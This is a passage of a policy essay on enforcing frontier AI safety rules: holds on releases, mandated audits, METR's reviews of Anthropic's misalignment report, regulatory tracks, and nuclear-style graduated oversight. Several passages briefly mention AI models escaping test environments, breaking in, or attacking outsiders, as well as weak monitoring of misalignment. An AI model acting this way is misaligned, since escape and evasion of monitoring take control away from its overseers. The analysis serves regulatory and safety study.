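The developer loses less profit than revenue, because it saves the cost of serving customers during the hold and some customers will buy later. In the running example, a two-week head start was worth $20 million in profit, about 7% of this revenue. The table shows how the cost of a hold depends on that percentage. The last column shows how long a hold would have to last to cost $39 million, the amount needed to deter the developer in that example from skipping the risk assessment.

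| Lost profit as a share of lost revenue | Cost of a 14-day hold | Hold that costs $39 million |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $20 million | 28 days |
| 25% | $70 million | 8 days |
| 50% | $140 million | 4 days |

Even in the first row, two weeks of delay cost more than six times the largest state fine.

Delay has another advantage over a capped fine, which is that its cost grows with the value of the model. Suppose a developer gains T days by skipping a test, the regulator catches it with probability p, and the penalty is a hold of H days on its next release. If a day is worth the same amount in both cases, the hold deters the developer when

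p × H ≥ T.

To deter a developer from gaining 14 days when it has an even chance of being caught, the regulator needs a hold of 28 days, whether a day is worth $1 million or $50 million. The regulator therefore doesn't need to estimate the developer's profits, and the penalty doesn't become trivial as the company grows.

But delaying a release can increase risk. If the new model is safer than the one it replaces, a delay keeps the less safe one in use. Customers who don't want to wait may also turn to a rival whose model is more dangerous.

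A hold of fixed length also gives the developer no reason to prepare better evidence of safety. Suppose each day of delay costs $5 million in profit, as in the second row of the table, and thorough evidence costs $10 million to prepare. If every release waits 14 days, the developer loses $70 million without the evidence and $80 million with it, so it doesn't prepare any. If good evidence ends the hold after four days, preparing it cuts the total loss to $30 million. Now suppose a shortage of reviewers adds ten days to both holds. The developer still saves $40 million by preparing the evidence, but it loses another $50 million per release for no benefit to anyone. Only the difference between the two holds affects its behavior, so a regulator that uses delay should keep the minimum wait short and hire enough staff to meet it.

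Before the developer runs its tests, the agency also has to decide what counts as good evidence. It should specify the tests and shorten the hold when the developer has completed all of them and handed over the full records. If it instead shortened the hold whenever the results looked reassuring, the developer would choose easy tests. If the records show a serious danger, the agency has a separate reason to stop the release.

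The state laws in California, New York and Illinois do not require official approval before a release, so for now their agencies cannot influence developers by delaying approval.

### The audits that laws require or propose

Illinois is the first state to require audits. Large developers must retain an independent third-party auditor each year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). This requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Wilson Sonsini, the developer must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but can impose security and confidentiality rules.

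The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Under the law, neither may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. That would rule out an auditor who owns shares in the developer, but presumably not one who hopes to be hired again next year. The developer must publish a high-level summary of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

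The auditor judges only whether the developer has substantially complied with its own framework, so a company that promises little can pass easily. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has few settled standards of this kind, so the first auditors will have to work many of them out. A yearly audit may also come months after a dangerous release. Even so, it can reveal that a company skips tests it has promised, which outsiders would struggle to learn otherwise.

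New York's legislature included a similar requirement in the RAISE Act but removed it after months of negotiation and heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The version that takes effect in January requires a developer's framework to cover third-party evaluation, according to the National Law Review, but does not require an audit. RAISE Act 2.0 would bring back annual outside audits. It would also require companies to report quarterly on research carried out by AI and have a senior officer certify their filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

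Certification appears to cost almost nothing, but it could change how a company prepares. An executive who has to sign a statement about a risk assessment will probably ask to see the assessment first and want subordinates to vouch for each part. Signing puts the executive's own reputation at stake, which the cap on the company's fines doesn't protect. The effect would be weak if the executive could sign without checking and face no consequences for a false statement.

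New York has also set up a public evaluator, the Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. It will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks companies submit, according to The Paypers. It has $55 million in donations and capital, so it doesn't depend on developers hiring it. The state should still disclose its donors, since a donor with a large stake in one developer would raise the same concern about independence as an audit fee from that developer.

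In Congress, two legislators have circulated a draft "Great American AI Act", under which the federal government would license and oversee private auditors, called independent verification organizations. Developers would still hire the auditors (DLA Piper, 2026). Virginia has ordered a study of the same idea. Licensing would keep out unqualified auditors, but a developer could still look for the most lenient licensed auditor. Some proposals would make audits voluntary and offer lighter rules to developers that accept an audit.

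### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much it matters who hires the auditor comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where high-polluting factories had to submit yearly audits of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left the others under the old one. The new system made several changes at once:

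- The experimenters assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- A separate team visited some plants soon after the audit and repeated a random sample of the measurements, a step known as a back-check.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which suggests they were inventing plausible numbers rather than making honest mistakes.

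Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully in the new one. The false reports under the old system therefore came mostly from the incentives, so replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones would not have been enough.

The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread among plants, and the plants that had polluted most made the largest cuts. For a regulator, this result matters more than truthful reporting, which would not have reduced pollution by itself.

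The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because each plant in the new system got all of them. The regulator could also back up its audits by ordering a plant to close or having its water and electricity cut off, and a plant far above the limit had good reason to fear this. An AI agency that could respond to a bad audit only with a $1 million fine might get more honest reports without changing developers' conduct much.

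A state could apply the same design to frontier AI by charging every large developer an equal levy, paying auditors from the pool and assigning them itself. A second team, perhaps from New York's center, could rerun a random fifth of the tests. Random assignment would be harder because there are few qualified evaluators, and many of them have worked for a frontier developer or hope to. Repeating a test is also harder than remeasuring smoke, because a model may behave differently on each run. But the team could run the test many times and compare the failure rates, as long as the developer kept the same version of the model available.

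### Paying private regulators to stay alert

Back-checks let a regulator reward good auditors, but it has to reward the right behavior. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) studied this problem in *Both Eyes Open*, using a model of "regulatory markets" where the government sets safety targets and AI companies must work with a licensed private regulator. The federal draft's verification organizations would have a role similar to that of these private regulators.

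In this model, each private regulator first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. The AI companies see that decision and then choose whether to develop their systems safely. They are racing for a large prize, and a company that neglects safety works faster. If the regulator catches such a company, it penalizes the company by slowing it down, in the main simulations to half the speed of a safe developer.

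Let the good tools and staff cost the regulator 1 unit and allow it to catch 60% of unsafe companies. A regulator that doesn't invest catches none. The government can't see the quality of a regulator directly, so it has to base the payment on results. Bova and colleagues compared two methods:

- A *bounty* pays the regulator for catching unsafe companies.
- A *vigilant payment* goes to every regulator, and the government takes it back if the regulator has missed an unsafe company.

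The table shows what a regulator earns after costs if either payment is 2 units, a figure chosen here for illustration.

| How companies behave | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, poor regulator | Vigilant payment, good regulator | Vigilant payment, poor regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always unsafe | 0.2 | 0 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Safe only if the regulator is good | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

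A bounty rewards good regulators only when companies are unsafe. Once companies notice that a regulator is good, they act safely, and the regulator has nobody to catch. It has then spent 1 unit and earned nothing, so it stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a regulator that catches nobody collects no bounties.

With the vigilant payment, a good regulator that deters everyone keeps its 2 units and earns 1 after costs, while a poor one lets unsafe companies through and loses the payment. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being a good regulator, which is 1 unit here.

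In simulations with 50 regulators and 50 companies, all of which tended to copy their more successful peers, bounties had almost no effect on anyone's behavior. Vigilant payments led many regulators to invest when competition pushed companies to take risks that society would not want. Some regulators still became complacent, because a poor regulator earns more than a good one if companies are safe regardless (last row of the table). Frontier developers are few and plan ahead more than these simulated companies do, but Bova and colleagues also rank vigilant payments above bounties when every player reasons ahead.

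The payment can also be too large. In the first row, a good regulator keeps its payment only if it catches both rival companies, which happens 36% of the time. If the payment rose above about 2.8 units, investing would be worthwhile even in this case. More regulators would then be strict, including with systems that pose little risk, and safe products would arrive later.

Vigilant payments work only if the government finds out about the violations that a regulator missed. Bova and colleagues assume that it always does. Suppose instead that it finds out with probability d. A poor regulator then keeps the payment v with probability 1 − d, while a good one keeps it for certain but spends 1 unit on quality. Being good pays only if v − 1 > v(1 − d), which simplifies to

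v × d > 1.

The payment must be more than 2 units if the government discovers half of the missed violations, and more than 10 if it discovers a tenth, which would be very expensive across a whole market. So private regulators don't remove the need for public investigators. Bova and colleagues also conclude that the government must keep a strong capacity to monitor AI companies. The back-checks in Gujarat provided this kind of monitoring for pollution.

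### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviews of frontier developers have so far been voluntary, and METR's reviews of Anthropic are among the most detailed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a chain of claims about misalignment, the tendency of a model to pursue aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic argues, for example, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment.

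In October, three METR researchers reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe had been low as of July. They thought this was mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and that safeguards and alignment training contributed less. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk.

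The review was useful even though Anthropic and the reviewers agreed on the level of risk. Safety that depends on what models can't yet do may disappear with the next model, while good safeguards might last longer. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly light and relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report, so the reviewers could test the reasoning but could not check the underlying records or establish whether the evidence was complete. Anthropic's own staff overlooked the missing transcripts at first, and a reviewer who read only a written account of the search would have had little chance of noticing the gap.

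Anthropic could also veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. Their criticism was strong enough to make this believable. Still, a reader who sees only published reviews can't know whether a company has blocked a more critical one.

For a second review, published on November 5, four METR researchers had far better access. They spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing employees, which allowed them to question a specific judgment by the company about its own limits. They again agreed in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk had been low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

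The public could check less of this second review. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the data could help competitors, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A regulator could solve part of this problem by reading the unredacted version in confidence, since its officials don't compete with Anthropic.

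METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, so it avoids the main conflict of interest in Gujarat. However, the companies supply it with access and tokens (free use of their models), according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. A reviewer that needs a company's permission for its next study has some reason to stay on good terms with that company. There are also personal ties. Mother Jones reports that one co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project, and that METR would now require a person in that situation to step aside. METR has still published harsh findings, which suggests that these pressures have not silenced it. A legal right of access, like the one Illinois gives its auditors, would make reviewers less dependent on a company's goodwill.

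Reviews also go out of date. Scripps News reports that METR found Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before October 2025. At that pace, models change as much between annual audits as they used to in two years. To keep audits current, a legislature could require a new one whenever a model's capabilities rise by a set amount, and at least once a year.

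## Letting developers choose between regulatory tracks

Reviews as thorough as METR's second one need scarce experts. A regulator could use those experts better if it knew which developers most needed a review. It can learn something about this by offering two or more sets of duties and seeing which one each developer chooses. Asking developers directly won't help much, because they will all describe themselves as safe.

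Letting developers choose between regulatory tracks is a form of what economists call screening. Insurers do it when they sell a cheaper policy with a large deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays. Drivers who expect few accidents are more willing to buy that policy, so the insurer learns something about a driver's risk from the choice that it couldn't observe directly.

### When a choice reveals risk

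Suppose a developer is either safer or riskier, and only the developer knows which. It can stay on a standard track, where routine procedures cost H a year, or join a test track, where they cost only L but it has to pass a demanding safety test. The test costs the safer developer Tₛ and the riskier developer a larger amount, Tᵣ, because the riskier developer would have to repair its models and retest them before it could pass.

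The two developers choose different tracks if two incentive constraints hold:

safer developer: L + Tₛ ≤ H

riskier developer: H ≤ L + Tᵣ

The table gives an example in millions of dollars, with H = 10, L = 3, Tₛ = 2 and Tᵣ = 12.

| Developer | Cost of standard track | Cost of test track | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 10 | 5 | Test track |
| Riskier | 10 | 15 | Standard track |

Together, the constraints require

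Tₛ ≤ H − L ≤ Tᵣ.

The middle term is the reward for taking the test, which is $7 million of routine procedures the developer can skip. With any reward between $2 million and $12 million, only the safer developer would take the test. With a smaller reward, neither developer takes it, and with a larger one, both do. That may not matter if the riskier developer repairs its models in order to pass, since it has then become safer, but it is a serious problem if the developer has found a way to pass without repairing anything.

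Complying with a uniform requirement doesn't show whether a developer is safer or riskier. If every developer must complete the same $10 million of procedures, both types complete them, and a regulator that thought a developer equally likely to be either type has no reason to change its mind. The documents themselves may still contain useful facts.

Offering a choice of tracks separates the two types of developer only if joining the lighter track costs one type more than the other. Suppose developers could join it by completing a long questionnaire instead of a test, and the questionnaire cost both types the same. Both would complete it if it cost $5 million, and neither would if it cost $8 million.

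A regulator with capped fines can use this method because the reward is waived procedures, not money. However, the reward can't be larger than the cost of the procedures the regulator can waive. If routine duties cost a developer only $1 million a year, waiving all of them for a year would not offset the cost of a $2 million test. An agency might then be tempted to invent procedures just to waive them, and every developer that stayed on the standard track would have to follow procedures that served no other purpose.

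### Fryer's audit and liability tracks

The Harvard economist Roland Fryer, in *The Economics of Regulating AI* (March 2026), argued that regulators often can't observe a company's true costs, motives or daily behavior, and that companies take advantage of this. He criticized current AI laws, including New York's RAISE Act, and said that companies he works with had dropped hiring algorithms that were more meritocratic than human judgment because of the legal risk. That example concerns discrimination law, so it is weak evidence about the burden of frontier safety rules.

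Fryer instead proposed letting companies choose between two tracks. On one, a company discloses everything to a certified auditor and gets lighter compliance duties in return. On the other, it keeps its secrets but accepts strict liability, which means it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. An audit is a small burden for a company with nothing to hide but would ruin one that is concealing a danger, so the risky company can be expected to choose liability.

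Both developers would prefer lower liability, so offering a choice of tracks works only if the numbers are right. Suppose that light compliance and the audit cost $5 million, and that an auditor has an 80% chance of finding a riskier developer's hidden problem, in which case the developer loses $100 million. Suppose also that an accident would do $2 billion of harm, and that the probability of one is 0.5% for the safer developer and 3% for the riskier one.

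| Developer | Expected cost of audit track | Expected cost of liability track | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | $5 million | $10 million | Audit |
| Riskier | $85 million | $60 million | Liability |

A cap on either penalty would lead both developers to choose the same track. If the state could fine a developer at most $3 million for what the auditor found, the audit track would cost the riskier developer $7.4 million, and it would choose that track, as the safer developer does. If the $3 million cap applied to liability instead, the liability track would cost the two developers $15,000 and $90,000, so both would choose it and neither would open its records.

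Fryer's menu is therefore a poor fit for a state that can impose only small fines, unless the state finds substitutes for large ones. On the audit track, an order to delay a release could cost a developer as much as the $100 million penalty. The liability track is harder to fix, because the damage from a catastrophe could exceed the value of everything the developer owns.

### Ball's legal protection for certified developers

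*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a different reward for developers. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. A developer that opted in and earned a certificate could not be sued under tort law, the law of compensation for injuries, when a user misused its model to harm someone.

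The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and it would leave consumer protection and civil rights law in place. It also would not cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as when an internal model escapes and attacks outsiders, so OpenAI could not have used it against claims over the Hugging Face attack.

Ball defended the protection by comparing AI to electricity and telephones. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he argued that no company could pay for every misuse of something as general as intelligence. He also suggested weaker versions, such as limiting the protection to incidents with less than $500 million of property damage, or having a certificate create a presumption of reasonable care that a victim could try to rebut.

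Developers might all seek the most lenient private body. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent body's license, which would end protection for every developer that body had certified. But if three of the five largest developers used the same body, the commission might hesitate to strip all three of protection at once.

A more basic flaw of legal protection as a screening device is that it is worth most to the developers most likely to cause harm. Suppose a certificate costs the safer developer $2 million and the riskier one $12 million, as in the test example, and that they expect to pay $5 million and $40 million a year for misuse. With full protection, both opt in. If the certificate removed only part of the liability, the riskier developer would opt in at 30% and the safer one at 40%, so with these numbers no level of protection attracts only the safer developer.

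Ball's plan could still improve safety by rewarding risky developers for meeting a higher standard, but only if the private bodies can tell whether a developer has fixed its model or merely got it to pass their checks.

California considered a similar reward, then weakened it. Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, sponsored the bill and hoped to become one of the certifying bodies, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The first version made a certificate a defense against claims for injury and property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The committee's analysis objected that immunity removes a reason to take care and leaves victims to bear their own losses. By May 2025, the certificate created only a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

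Under the law the governor signed in September 2026, a voluntary audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. If judges and juries gave an audit enough weight to cut expected liability by a tenth, the two developers in the example would save $500,000 and $4 million, neither of which covers the cost of the certificate. Developers may be more attracted by the reduced paperwork, since the state must let them reuse audits they commissioned for substantially similar requirements. Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot in May 2026 that also offers developers some help in court, according to Fathom (2026).

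### Which requirements a menu can enforce

A badly chosen standard won't work even with a generous reward. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) worked out which requirements a regulator can enforce when it sees only a model's behavior on a sample of test data.

In their setup, a provider pays an entry fee, C, and picks a license from a menu. The license is worth more or less to the provider depending on the test results, up to a maximum of R. The regulator wants two things:

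- No non-compliant provider can expect to recover its fee, whichever license it picks.
- Every compliant provider can find a license that it expects to be worth more than C.

Singh and colleagues proved that a menu can achieve both if and only if the non-compliant behaviors form a closed, convex set, called a credal set. A closed set includes its own boundary, so a model exactly at the limit is non-compliant. Convexity means that any random mixture of non-compliant models is also non-compliant.

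To see the reason for convexity, suppose a provider answers half of all requests with one failing model and half with another. The expected value of any license for this mixture is the average of its expected values for the two models. If the provider couldn't recover the fee with either model alone, it can't with the mixture. So if the mixture is compliant under the rule, the regulator must either exclude it or offer a license that is also profitable for at least one of the failing models.

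Take a rule that a service must refuse more than 70% of dangerous requests about biology and more than 70% of those about hacking.

| Service | Refusals in biology | Refusals in hacking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 55% | Fails |
| Model B | 55% | 95% | Fails |
| Random mixture of A and B | 75% | 75% | Passes |

The provider passes without improving either model. A person who wants help with a weapon can repeat a request that Model A refused until the service happens to send it to Model B, even though the mixture does refuse 75% of the time.

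The same problem affects most checklists. Each item may be enforceable on its own, but a provider that fails any item fails the checklist, and the combined set of failures is usually not convex. Rules about a model's worst result have this problem, unlike rules about its average result.

A regulator can close the gap by treating every mixture of failing models as a failure. This keeps out non-compliant providers but also excludes some compliant ones. In the example, a service would have to refuse more than 85% of requests on average across the two subjects. A single model that refused 80% in each would satisfy the written rule but lose its license, because its results would match those of an even mixture of two failing models, one that refuses 100% in the first subject and 60% in the second, and another that does the reverse.

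The other remedy is to regulate the average directly. A rule that the two rates must average more than 70% is enforceable, but a model could satisfy it with 100% in hacking and 45% in biology. The stricter remedy seems better for catastrophic risks, where weakness in one subject may be enough to cause a disaster, even though it rejects some acceptable models.

Another problem is that a bad model will sometimes pass by chance. In the simplest license, a provider pays a fee C and gets the full value R if it passes and nothing if it fails, so a non-compliant provider stays out only if its chance of passing is at most C/R. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues set the fee at 15 and the maximum value at 250, a ratio of 6%. If a state could charge only $1 million and the right to release a model were worth $1 billion, the test could pass no more than one bad model in 1,000 and still deter non-compliant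 developers. With a less accurate test, developers could expect to profit by submitting bad models until one passed.

The experiment used two image classifiers that distinguish land birds from waterbirds. In the training photographs, 95% of the waterbirds appeared against water, so a classifier could do well by looking at the background. The classifier that often relied on this shortcut never recovered its fee, while the license of the classifier trained to avoid it rose to the maximum value. The experimenters knew which shortcut to test for. But the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) points out that, for frontier models, evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to build.

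### Few developers and uncertain risks

Real developers come in more than two types. Suppose five developers would have to spend $2 million, $4 million, $6 million, $8 million and $12 million to pass the safety test. If the reward for passing is $7 million, the first three take the test. The regulator learns whether each developer's cost is above or below $7 million, but it treats the third developer the same as the first.

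An agency that oversees thousands of firms could adjust the reward until a sensible share of them took the test. An agency that oversees only five has few choices to learn from, and one unusual developer can mislead it. For example, a very safe company might avoid an audit to protect methods that are valuable to rivals, and the agency would wrongly conclude that it was risky. Even correct incentives may not separate safe developers from risky ones. *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), a paper on certification and insurance, found that all types can still make the same choice when incentives are strong enough to separate them.

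The cost of passing the test also has to depend on how dangerous a developer's models are, rather than on the developer's size or connections. *Delegation Rights* (2026), which models certification for AI agents, warns that a needlessly expensive or opaque standard becomes a barrier to entry. If the test required a large legal department, the biggest developer could pass it most cheaply, however risky its models were.

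A contest could let the agency avoid guessing how much each developer can spend on safety. In *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) proposed that a regulator reject every model below a minimum safety score and randomly pair the rest. The safer model in each pair would win a prize, such as faster approval, and the other could still go on the market. In their simulations, this raised compliance by about 20% compared with a minimum standard alone. But the contest needs a single score for safety, and with five developers, one would have no opponent. It also rewards a model for being safer than its rival, even if both barely pass.

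Screening also assumes that developers know their own risk. Anthropic at first overlooked a break-in by one of its models while searching for that kind of incident, so a developer may mistakenly believe it belongs on the lighter track. That track could then exempt it from the procedure that would have found the fault.

Whether this makes the public less safe depends on how many faults the test catches. Suppose routine procedures find a dangerous fault 50% of the time and the reduced version finds it 10% of the time. If the test catches 80% of faults, a fault escapes both checks on the test track 18% of the time, compared with 50% on the standard track. If the test catches only 30%, a fault escapes both checks 63% of the time. The test track is safer only if the test catches more than about 44% of faults.

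The agency can avoid most of this danger by waiving procedures that rarely uncover problems, such as duplicate filings, and keeping incident reports and surprise inspections on both tracks. It should also make developers qualify again with each major model. The test should be mandatory for the most serious hazards, because in the two-type example the riskier developer is the one that skips it.

*Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) describes a way to encourage testing without asking a developer to choose a track before it understands its product. In the paper's model, a firm starts with a rough idea of the risk and can pay to learn more before it launches. It pays a penalty only if the product causes damage, and a cap keeps the penalty below the full harm. Charging every firm the maximum leads to too little testing if the ratio of the harm to the product's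 social benefit is higher than the ratio of the cap to the firm's profit. The regulator can get more testing by lowering the penalty for firms that had stronger evidence of safety when they launched.

A single published schedule of this kind can replace a menu of tracks. It also corrects the weakness of the test track, because firms that believe their product is riskier gather more evidence before launching. But small fines limit its value. With a $3 million maximum fine and a 10% chance of damage, even perfect evidence would save a developer only $300,000 in expected fines, which wouldn't cover the cost of much testing. An agency could strengthen the incentive by promising a shorter post-incident review to developers whose records show thorough testing, while keeping every pre-release check.

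## Graduated oversight in nuclear power and banking

Operators of American nuclear reactors can't choose how closely the state watches them, unlike a developer that can choose between regulatory tracks. Every quarter, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews each reactor's record and uses published rules to decide how much extra inspection it needs. Bank supervisors do something similar in private, with more room for judgment. Both put firms with poor records under closer scrutiny, as in Harrington's model, and can also stop a firm from doing things it wants to do.

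### How the NRC grades a reactor

The NRC started its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000. Inspectors record findings, which are faults in how the operator runs the plant. Operators also submit nearly two dozen performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, according to Beyond Nuclear's *Reactor Performance* (2024). The NRC gives each finding and indicator a color for its effect on safety. Green means very low significance, White low to moderate, Yellow substantial and Red high.

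The NRC uses these colors to place the reactor in one of five columns of a table called the action matrix. Its assessment manual (NRC, 2026) lists what the operator and the agency must do as performance gets worse.

| Column | What puts a reactor there | Extra inspection | Fee for the extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only Green results, or White findings that the operator identified itself | None | None |
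| 2 | Other White results | 16–40 hours for one, 80–120 hours for two | $5,400–$13,500 for one, $27,000–$40,400 for two |
| 3 | One Yellow result | About 200 hours | $67,400 |
| 4 | Several Yellow results or one Red | About 3,000 hours | $1.01 million |
| 5 | Unacceptable performance | The reactor may not operate | Not applicable |

The inspections also become more independent. In Column 2, inspectors challenge the operator's analysis of what went wrong but don't have to repeat it, according to the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026). In Column 3, the NRC (2021) requires them to check for themselves whether the same fault exists elsewhere in the plant. For Column 4, the NRC plans a three-week visit that covers the plant's design, security, and safety culture (how staff treat safety in their daily work). If an inspection doesn't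 meet all its objectives, the NRC normally continues it or returns for another.

The operator pays for all of this by the hour. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) raised the rate from $318 to $337 in August, mainly because the agency had a smaller staff and so fewer working hours over which to spread its costs.

As of 2025, the NRC can also fine an operator up to about $372,000 per violation per day. The fee for a Column 4 inspection is nearly three times the maximum daily fine, but the fee for a single White finding is less than 4% of that maximum. Fees alone would rarely be large enough to worry a power station's owner.

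Getting ready for the inspectors costs far more. The operator has to find the root cause of each problem, look for similar faults and fix them. ScottMadden (2013), a consulting firm, estimated that preparing for a Column 4 inspection and correcting the problems could cost $100 million to $200 million. ScottMadden sells help with these inspections, so it has a reason to estimate high. But even a tenth of the lower figure would be 27 times the maximum daily fine. Much of the money goes into repairs, so it isn't purely a burden.

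Deterring the developer in the running example takes $39 million on top of the fine, but a 3,000-hour inspection billed at the NRC's rate would add only $1 million. An AI regulator that copied the fee but not the demanding inspection would therefore gain little deterrence.

### One reactor's path through the columns

In 2004 the operator of the Palo Verde plant in Arizona discovered that it had left air in pipes for emergency cooling water at all three of its reactors. In an accident, the air might have disabled the pumps. The NRC issued a Yellow finding. Problems with an emergency generator at Unit 3 then led to a White finding, and in early 2007 the NRC moved that reactor to Column 4. A large team inspected the plant later that year, and in 2009, after the operator had made a long list of corrections, the NRC returned Unit 3 to ordinary oversight.

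The Union of Concerned Scientists (2011), a frequent critic of the NRC, called Palo Verde a success story for the process. But it found that nearly 20% of all operating reactors had spent at least 40% of the previous decade in the worse columns, and concluded that the NRC was too slow to restore good performance.

Some stays are shorter. ScottMadden describes a station that entered Column 3 because of weaknesses in its security program, passed the follow-up inspection and returned to Column 1. But a frontier developer may release several generations of models in the two years a plant might spend in Column 4. An AI regulator would need to complete its reviews in weeks or a few months to avoid examining models that the company had already replaced.

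### What the NRC changed in 2025 and 2026

Congress told the NRC in 2024 to make its oversight more efficient, and the president told it by executive order in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens. The agency has since changed the rules for moving between columns and the amount of inspection every plant receives.

The five-member commission that heads the NRC approved two changes to the columns in January 2026, according to the agency's *Staff Requirements* (2026). White findings that an operator identifies itself no longer count toward its column, though inspectors still check the repair. Several White findings together also no longer put an operator in Column 3, whereas previously three in one area of performance were enough. Three of the five commissioners disapproved at least part of the package, according to the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026).

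The credit for finding their own faults gives operators more reason to report them rather than stay silent. NRC staff estimated in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (2025) that about 20% of White findings over the previous decade would have qualified for the credit. That share could rise now that operators have more to gain from looking for faults.

Staff defended the second change on the grounds that no reactor had reached Column 3 through accumulated White findings since 2015. But the old rule may have deterred operators from accumulating them. An operator with two White findings had a strong reason to avoid a third, and that reason is now weaker. The benefit of removing the rule also seems small, because it placed little burden on operators who never triggered it.

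The larger change was to the baseline inspections that every plant receives, whatever its column. The NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) proposed cutting them by 38%, from 2,018 to 1,245 hours per site per year. In a vote published by the NRC, one commissioner noted that the hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012.

| Baseline inspection area | Hours per year before | Hours per year proposed |
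|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Checks on how operators fix problems, indicators and events | 327 | 165 |

The commissioners approved the plan in March with some changes, recorded in the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026). Staff had wanted a 175-hour engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners chose one every three years, which averages about 58 hours a year, down from 280. They also kept a separate team inspection of how operators fix problems, which staff had wanted to drop. The final range for security inspections was 149 to 170 hours, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

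At the current hourly rate, the proposed cut would save each site about $260,000 a year in fees, plus the time its staff spend with inspectors. The case for the cut is based on 25 years of improvement. Events that could have led to a serious accident have fallen by about 60% since 2000, and unplanned shutdowns are about half as common as in the program's first five years. Findings worse than Green have been about 70% less common since 2015 than before, partly because the NRC changed how it judges security problems.

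These trends don't show how much inspection contributed to the improvement, because operators also upgraded their equipment and maintenance. If inspectors caused much of the progress, fewer inspections could slowly undo it. NRC staff acknowledged that inspectors may miss hidden faults and notice declining performance later. The agency plans to assess the results by December 2028, but it is cutting inspections at every plant, so it will have no plants under the old program for comparison. Cutting inspections at half the sites first would have produced much better evidence.

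Another change determines which faults the public hears about. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that, under screening rules effective May 18, 2026, inspectors generally document a fault as a finding only if it had an actual effect. If it only could have made the plant less reliable later, they treat it as minor, though operators still have to correct it. One NRC regional office formally declined to support the new rules.

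The NRC can perhaps record fewer near misses safely because it has decades of them on file, but an AI agency has no such history to rely on. Suppose a developer discovers that its agents could have escaped a test environment through an unlocked connection, but none did. A rule based on actual effects would leave this discovery out of the record, even though it might be the best available warning of a later escape.

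### Why inspectors live near the plant

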